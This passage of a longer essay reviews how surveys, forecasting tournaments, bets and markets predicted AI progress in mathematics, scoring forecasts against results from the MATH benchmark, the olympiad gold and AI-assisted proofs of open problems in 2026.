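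Changes of wording can distort estimates much more when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite a finding by the team behind the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then another 13 years earlier by October 2023. Adding four venues to the 2023 survey doesn't explain the second change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as everyone else. The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

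A large move in the forecasts is not a fault in itself, since forecasters should change their minds when they get important news. But respondents hardly applied the news to particular tasks. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only a year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Among respondents asked for years, the average date for publishable theorems didn't move at all. In 2023 the median date for solving a famous open problem was three years later than the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task. These two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because no human had solved those problems either and the questions went to different random groups, but it is hard to see how one coherent view of the future could produce this pattern.

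Some of the change between survey rounds could come from sampling different people. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2019 by resurveying respondents from 2016 and matching 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's date for machines outperforming humans at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. A separate sample of new respondents gave 2060, using a somewhat easier definition of human-level AI. Repeated surveys of a standing panel, such as the monthly one behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, make it easier to see whether individuals are changing their minds.

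### Scoring the 2016 survey

In February 2023 a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 forecasts for all 32 tasks, using the answers of respondents who had been asked to name years. He judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was initially 0.19, but it rose to 0.21 after readers persuaded him to change his verdict on two tasks, playing the video game StarCraft and explaining an AI's moves in a game.

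He also calculated what the score would have been with different dates. It would have been 0.26 if all the experts' waiting times had been multiplied by 1.5, and 0.29 if they had been divided by 1.5. The experts were therefore about right on the overall speed of progress. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31, which suggests that the experts also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

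However, 0.21 is not an impressive score, because someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that actually became feasible, would have scored about the same (0.31 × 0.69). Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the experts' detailed knowledge of the tasks still gained them little over this uniform guess. The scoring method was slightly unfair to them, though, because it rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability given in the survey. For example, a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten was scored as having a 10% chance after five and a half years.

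Alexander reviewed the same forecasts later in 2023 and was more enthusiastic. He found that AI had achieved six tasks earlier than the median date and six later, with no overall bias. The experts had even named 2023 as the year AI would write good high-school history essays. Of the tasks they had been 90% sure AI would achieve by then, the only one it hadn't was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

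The two reviewers mostly agree on what had happened, but not on the essays. Alexander counted the essay task as achieved, whereas the Rethink Priorities researcher found evidence only of mediocre marks. Whether AI has succeeded at this task can therefore depend on which teacher grades the essay, and neither reviewer had resolution criteria from 2016 to settle it.

The 2022 survey suggests that the earlier success was partly luck. By Alexander's count, nine tasks had arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. Some had already happened when the survey was taken. An AI program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, for example, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more tasks about three months after the survey, and respondents had expected those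 to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that many people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of a given difficulty. Someone who always says "six years" about moderately hard problems will be right if asked in 2016 about something that arrives in 2022, but will wrongly predict 2028 if asked again in the summer of 2022. Between the surveys, the predicted dates would have moved six years later if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone had kept to a fixed date. The median change was three years, halfway between.

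### How a fair average can hide large misses on mathematics

Both reviews were finished more than two years before DeepSeek's Putnam result. When Alexander counted the milestones reached earlier or later than forecast, the Putnam and publishable theorems were in neither group, because they hadn't happened and were forecast for 2051 and 2066. Such a count can't identify a forecast as decades too late until the event happens.

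The Brier score in the Rethink Priorities analysis had the same limitation. The median respondent had given the Putnam milestone less than a 10% chance by early 2023, which the method treated as 10%. Since AI hadn't reached the milestone by then, the forecast scored 0.01, one of the best possible scores under this method. A forecast that gave a 10% chance by 2020 and an even chance by 2026 would have scored the same, although it would have been off by less than a year instead of about 25 years.

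Averaging also dilutes large misses. Mathematics accounts for two of the 32 tasks, and each counts as much as Angry Birds or folding laundry. Even if both mathematics milestones had been reached by February 2023, each would have added 0.81 instead of 0.01 to the total, and the average would have risen only from 0.21 to 0.26. If the errors are measured in years, averaging also lets mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A milestone that arrives 25 years early offsets five that each arrive five years late. By 2023 AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics, so some errors were already cancelling out.

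In 2016 the median respondent gave each of the two mathematics milestones a 5% chance of being reached within ten years. The two mistakes were closely related, because the same advances in language models made progress on both milestones possible.

The 2022 respondents did much worse than their predecessors on average across the list, but those who were asked for a year gave 2027 for the Putnam, which was only about two years late. Their date for publishable theorems was 29 years earlier than in the 2016 survey, while the dates for most other tasks had moved later. Researchers therefore seem to have noticed something about AI and mathematics between the two surveys, even though they misjudged tasks that AI could already do.

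## Forecasting tournaments on mathematics tests and olympiads

Surveys such as those by AI Impacts mostly collect quick answers from people who gain nothing by being right. Forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, let participants revise their answers, and settle each question by written rules on a fixed date. Since 2021, several forecasting exercises have included questions about AI and mathematics, and enough deadlines have passed to score the answers.

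### Steinhardt's contest on the MATH benchmark

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group asked forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

Steinhardt's group had released one of the benchmarks, MATH, that January. Its problems come from American contests for the best high-school mathematicians, and a system has to produce each answer rather than choose from a list. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, wrote in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, while the best AI system of early 2021 scored about 7%. The benchmark's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew,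 and they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms.

The forecasters' central estimate for the best score in June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual best was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). According to Cotra, the forecasters had thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. They also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, where the best score was 68%.

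The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while the results on two image and video benchmarks fell inside. If the intervals had been right and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so the second miss adds less evidence than an independent one would.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the central estimate would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Google had trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens (fragments of words) of mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The scores available to forecasters in 2021 came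 from models that answered without these aids, so they were a poor guide to what a language model could do.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter, but Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software with no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected as much as 52% by 2025, and he suspected that most of his colleagues would have predicted an even lower score.

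Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), and they did much better. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's score on MMLU was at the 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judges that Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, because the MMLU score again fell far outside their range.

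The MATH result depended on the contest's rules. OpenAI had also developed a method for picking the best of many attempts, which added about ten points but was trained on data that the rules excluded. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's central estimate would have been too low rather than slightly too high. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool for running code, which the rules also excluded because they barred calculators.

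One forecaster withdrew from the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. AI companies often know the best score before outsiders do, and confidentiality keeps the best-informed people out of forecasting tournaments.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, although *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two figures.

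Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the arrangements in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined a team of their own kind, specialists or superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The institute merged the teams so that specialists and superforecasters argued with each other, and everyone revised again.
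4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and they wrote more than five million words. The institute set money aside to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. In a separate experiment by Karger's group with 1,500 members of the public, people who were paid for accuracy made better forecasts than people who were not, so the bonuses probably helped.

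The specialists were volunteers willing to take part for four months, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. Some had links to the effective altruism movement, and they were perhaps younger than most people would expect experts to be. More of the specialists than of the superforecasters dropped out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The organisers had too few early answers to short-range questions, such as those on mathematics, to measure any change.

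By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table gives the probabilities for the four AI outcomes, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
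| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models made all four outcomes more likely, so the forecasters' four mistakes may not be separate. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. If one advance could cause all four, the chance could be as high as each group's lowest probability for a single outcome, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists.

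Superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark from the beginning. In the first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for the best score in 2024 was 55%, and Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt attributes the low forecasts to the superforecasters' failure to predict Minerva. He allows that they may have run out of time, but thinks the forecasts still show that their intuitions were miscalibrated. They raised their forecasts after discussion, but not by enough.

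Specialists were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but not overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Specialists did worse on climate technology, which helps to explain why they had no overall advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general expectation of rapid change, as well as from knowledge of the field.

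### What combining forecasts can correct

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But on the olympiad question, the no-change rule would have put the chance of an AI winning gold at zero.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

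Combining works because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose three forecasters give 10%, 30% and 80% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, or 0.45 on average. Their mean forecast is 40%, which scores 0.36. If *p*ᵢ is each person's probability, *p̄* is the mean of the *n* forecasts and *o* is the outcome, then

average of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

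The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree, so the mean forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. The institute used medians, which lack this guarantee but usually have a similar effect.

The formula also shows when combining forecasts doesn't help. If everybody gives a gold medal a probability of about 2%, the last term is close to zero and the combined forecast is about as wrong as each person's. On AI, most of the forecasters' error was in the same direction, so adding more people with the same expectations would not have corrected it.

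### The olympiad gold of July 2025

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth seven points each. About 8% win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), which announced Google DeepMind's result.

A year earlier, in July 2024, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that the 2025 system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. The system explored several approaches at once and scored 35 points.

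OpenAI announced the same score two days before DeepMind. Both companies' systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, as Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said its model had worked without tools or internet access and the company hadn't relied on narrow, task-specific methods. The threshold for gold that year was exactly 35, so one point fewer would have meant silver.

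In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had seen AlphaGo's win as evidence that AI can improve very suddenly, discussed AI's chances of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their odds that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's olympiad would be able to win gold. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

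| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | Over 16% | Under 0.71 |
| Christiano | Early 2022 | Under 8% | Over 0.85 |
| Tournament specialists | By October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Tournament superforecasters | By October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility rather than money. Christiano treated his own probability of a gold medal as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. He measured the stake in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two men's probabilities for what happened. Yudkowsky stood to gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, from a gold, so an observer who had trusted them equally would then give him twice the weight. Christiano stood to gain only log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, if there was no gold. He later agreed with a reader that doubling the weight was too much, since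 neither man had studied the question carefully. Yudkowsky was nearer to the truth, but at 16% he too thought a gold medal unlikely.

Christiano gave a separate 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. In 2024 DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system failed it. In 2025 both companies' systems failed problem 6. This smaller forecast therefore held up, though without the exception a judge might have counted the 2024 result against it.

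The deadline had caused confusion too. At one point in the discussion, both men had referred to the end of 2025. Christiano explained on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the 2025 contest. The medal came early enough that the difference didn't matter.

### Why forecasters missed the gold medal

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the best system still got half of the MATH problems wrong. Olympiad problems are much harder and require full proofs. A low probability was understandable, although 2.3% was very low given that a new method could appear in almost three years.

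Christiano's reasoning was more detailed. He first put the chance below 4%, then raised it after looking up past problems and the scores needed for medals. In some years four solved problems had been enough for gold, and he thought a machine could handle most geometry and many kinds of equation by mechanical methods, so it might win gold in a lucky year. A former olympiad medallist who helped judge a similar contest replied that this made gold much easier than solving the hardest problem. Breaking the milestone into parts moved Christiano's estimate in the right direction, but he was thinking mainly about which problems would suit a machine. The winning systems were language models that wrote out proofs for five of the six problems, so he had underestimated how broadly such systems would improve.

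Forecasters also had to guess whether a company would enter and announce the result. On Manifold, a play-money market, one trader in early 2022 pushed the probability of gold down from 58% to 40%. The market had been far more optimistic than the tournament, but traders who thought it was wrong had little reason to tie up play money for more than three years to correct it. In July 2025 the price fell from about 50% to about 26% in the week before the announcement, because nobody had reported an attempt. The best publicly available model had scored only about 31% of the points on that year's problems, compared with 83% for the companies' unreleased systems, so even in the final week forecasters using public results were behind the companies' actual progress.

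### The AI 2025 survey

A later survey, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), produced more accurate forecasts on mathematics. It ran from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and asked 421 respondents what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most were recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI.

The mathematics question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems that usually take specialists hours or days. Like olympiad problems, they have known solutions. Each has an answer that a computer can check and that is almost impossible to guess. The research organisation Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, published the survey's results in early 2026.

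| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

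The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was off by less than one point, partly by coincidence. On December 20, in the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. Binksmith and colleagues report that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below that score. The median of the later answers must therefore have been at least 40%, and was probably higher. The overall median combined early forecasts that were far too low with later ones that may have been somewhat too high.

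The 20-point miss on Cybench was partly the organisers' fault. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from the correct starting point, their median would have been 72% and the miss ten points. Epoch AI also found from respondents' written explanations that some hadn't extended past trends, while others thought companies would avoid publicising a high score for hacking.

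### A shorter horizon or a visible trend

The AI 2025 respondents looked about a year ahead, while the tournament's participants predicted an olympiad almost three years away. The shorter horizon probably helped because it allowed fewer surprises, but it can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt's forecasters were looking only nine months ahead when their contest closed in September 2021, and they still missed the MATH score by 38 points. Traders on Manifold were still betting against an olympiad gold within days of the announcement.

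The results are better explained by whether forecasters had seen a recent, rapid improvement. In 2021, scores on MATH were low and the benchmark was only months old. By July 2022, Minerva's jump in score was public, and both Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters then predicted the next year's score well, over a slightly longer horizon than the one on which the Hypermind forecasters had failed. However, the 2022 forecasters were different people, and they had just seen a cautious forecast turn out too low.

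The AI 2025 survey offers a closer comparison, because everyone answered the same question over nearly the same horizon. People who answered before o3 gave forecasts that were far too low, and those who answered a few weeks later gave much higher ones. A few weeks' difference in horizon can't explain that gap. Respondents chose when to answer, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is good evidence that recent results affected the forecasts more than the length of the horizon did.

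The respondents' general optimism may have helped too. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were much less likely than the tournament's superforecasters to dismiss a high score. But within the survey, people who expected this after 2030 did at least as well as those who expected it sooner. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also seven points too high, so expecting rapid progress didn't always make forecasts more accurate.

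Even when a trend is visible, extrapolating it fails if the rate of growth rises. Respondents expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. They started from an outdated figure, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew to about 4.8 times its starting level.

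It also doesn't help before the first jump on a new benchmark. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested using the early history of other benchmarks as a base rate. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. The best score on MATH rose from about 7% to 50.3% in a year and a half, and on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% in weeks. People remember these cases because the jumps were large, so the cases don't show how common such jumps are. But they suggest that a forecaster facing a new benchmark with very low scores should have assigned much more probability to scores above 20% than the Hypermind forecasters did in 2021.

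## Forecasts for unsolved mathematical problems and the results of 2026

Unlike the benchmark and olympiad problems in the forecasting tournaments, the seven Millennium Prize Problems had no known answers when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for them in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, so forecasters had almost no history to work from. Most thought it unlikely that AI would help solve another before 2030. In 2026 AI systems solved, or helped to solve, two more of the problems and half of another.

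### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Every month for three years, the panel answers questions about AI's progress and effects. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. Participants explain their reasoning, and the institute plans to repeat many of the questions. None of the four expert groups consists of mathematicians.

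In the second round, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median estimate for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The two groups agreed, unlike on the olympiad question in the 2022 tournament.

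There was much less agreement within the expert group. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but a quarter gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

### How one superforecaster reached 40%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and explained his reasoning to the institute.

Mayland started with the wording, which says AI has "substantially assisted" if five mathematicians who specialise in the problem would agree that AI's part of the solution was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. He expected some people to apply this test more generously than others and allowed for that.

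He then found that the LEAP question leaves the Clay Institute to decide whether a problem is solved. By Mayland's account, the institute has three conditions: a qualifying outlet must have published the solution, at least two years must have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Any solution recognised by the end of 2027 would therefore have to be in print by the end of 2025. Mayland thought the chance of this negligible, so he lowered his forecast to 2%. The institute had also taken much longer than the two-year minimum over the Poincaré conjecture, announcing the prize seven years after publication.

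The base rate was less helpful. His interviewer suggested a rate of one solution every 25 years, since the prizes date from 2000. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, date from 1822, and P versus NP, a question about the limits of fast computation, has had a precise statement since 1971. He estimated that the problems were about 100 years old on average, with one solved in that time.

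One solution every 25 years implies about an 18% chance of at least one in the next five years (1 − 0.96⁵), while one every 100 years implies about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). Both figures cover solutions by anybody, with or without AI, and neither allows for the two-year wait. The panel's 20% was therefore already higher than the historical record alone would justify.

Mayland didn't know how much weight to give to AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks. He thought the hardest FrontierMath questions were closer to the Millennium problems than olympiad questions are, but the Millennium problems need deep thought over very long periods. He also noted that a problem that is very hard for people can be easier for a machine.

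A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Early in 2025 Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he took it fairly seriously. He thought other panelists had either missed the remark or paid more attention to Clay's rules.

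Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed, either because he had underestimated the pace of progress or because he had believed too much of the hype. He thought underestimating progress was the more likely mistake, because DeepMind's existing systems were not going to get worse.

Hassabis's remark turned out to be good evidence. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem existed by early October 2026, at most about three months after his date, although it came from a rival company. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the internal model behind that solution with hundreds of further results. Hassabis's forecast is one success by a chief executive, but there have also been failures, such as Elon Musk's date for AI more intelligent than any human. Mayland was also right to use the remark cautiously rather than treat it as a promise and go far above 40%.

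### Metaculus on the individual problems

In November 2025, the 230 participants in isinlor's Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) put the chance at 38%. Smaller groups forecast the dates in the table. The two rows about an independent AI come from a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

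| Event | Forecast made | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | September 2031 | 61 |
| An AI working independently solves one | November 2025 | June 2035 | 20 |
| An AI working independently solves one | June 2026 | December 2035 | 17 |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | November 2025 | May 2052 | 21 |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | December 2059 | 21 |
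| P versus NP | November 2025 | September 2072 | 21 |

The 2031 date is consistent with the last three rows. If each of the six remaining problems had an 11% chance of being solved by September 2031, independently of the others, the chance of solving at least one by then would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. A problem with an 11% chance of being solved by 2031 can still have a median date decades later.

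The forecast for the next problem to be solved was also much better than the forecasts for particular problems. Its forecasters gave a 25% chance of a solution by October 2028, so a solution in 2026 was early but not outlandish. Forecasting a particular problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, requires knowing both how fast mathematics will progress and which problem will be solved, and nobody had much idea about the second.

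Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast for an independent AI moved six months later, although AI had made its first major discovery in mathematics in May 2026. With so few participants, a few people joining or leaving can move the median this much. Most people also had little reason to update a forecast about the 2030s. The June forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030, so they were less confident in a late date than the median alone suggests.

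### What mathematicians expected

Mathematicians have made few forecasts with dates. In an essay from 2000, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers considered whether mathematics would still exist in 2099, and expected computers to overtake people at proving theorems during the century. This was a safe forecast because the period was so long that almost any date would have fitted it.

Terence Tao was more specific, writing in 2023 that he expected the AI of 2026 to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof checkers. This is probably the best forecast in this section. He got the year right, and people trusted the most important proof of 2026 because a proof checker had accepted it. If anything, "co-author" understated AI's part in some of the results.

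In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto whom Epoch AI calls a careful observer of AI's progress in mathematics, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Litt bet that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025 at a cost similar to that of human experts. He gave odds of three to one, which make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. By early 2026 he expected to lose. Litt also judges whether the papers are good enough, so the result depends partly on his opinion.

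Hardly any mathematicians were trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to a *Scientific American* article of May 19, 2026 (Howlett, *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery*). The amount of human effort, usually some indication of how close a solution is, was a poor guide here because people can start an AI system on a hopeless problem with little effort and no risk to their careers.

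Some judgements about what AI could do went out of date within weeks. In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof takes hundreds of steps, and language models tended to cover gaps with plausible filler. Eleven weeks later OpenAI published a 199-page proof by its model.

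### From minor Erdős problems to the Jacobian conjecture

The first results of 2026 were small. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, tried OpenAI's models on batches of problems from Thomas Bloom's website of Paul Erdős's questions. On Christmas morning in 2025 they announced that a model had settled problem 333, but a few hours later someone found that Erdős had settled it in 1977. On January 4 they succeeded with problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

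Barreto and Price had noticed that the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, and did better when they made the problem sound easier than it was. Its performance depended on elicitation, the prompts, tools and running time that people use to draw an ability out of a model. Someone who had told the same model the truth about the problem would have underestimated its ability, and forecasts based on such trials would have predicted dates that were too late.

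On May 20 OpenAI announced a much more important result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit that most mathematicians believed was correct. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed the limit, using algebraic number theory, a distant subject that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that no earlier proof by an AI had come close. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques on other problems.

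In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that send each point in space to a point given by a formula that uses only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. The conjecture implies that if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, no two points land in the same place. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, as Roytburg explains. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

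On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. They included solutions to three more Erdős problems.

Two of the best-known results up to this point were counterexamples. A counterexample can be much easier to check than to find, and a machine can try enormous numbers of candidates. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded in August that AI would keep refuting conjectures but would need much longer to prove a deep one.

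### The October release

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the problems as solved in full and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Most proved or disproved a general statement, so the idea that AI was good only at finding counterexamples no longer held. OpenAI supplied complete computer-checkable proofs for 42% of the problems. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

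The results covered most broad areas of mathematics. In one, OpenAI's model settled a famous question about polynomial equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. It proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that this was true for solutions in whole numbers.

The 199-page proof was about the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

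ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s*. The places where the function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros in question lie in a vertical strip where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that they all lie on the centre line, where it is 1/2.

Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of the strip, which narrowed higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and by symmetry none has one below 1/8. It follows that the true number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that bound to about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, the two bounds are 10²¹ and 10¹².

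The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of this result as "complete science fiction" (*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Another number theorist, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. These reactions came after the event, as the Go players' did in 2016, but dozens of mathematicians put theirs in writing within three days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the event in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). He knew of no direct practical uses for the results, but expected mathematicians to do new things with the ideas once they understood them.

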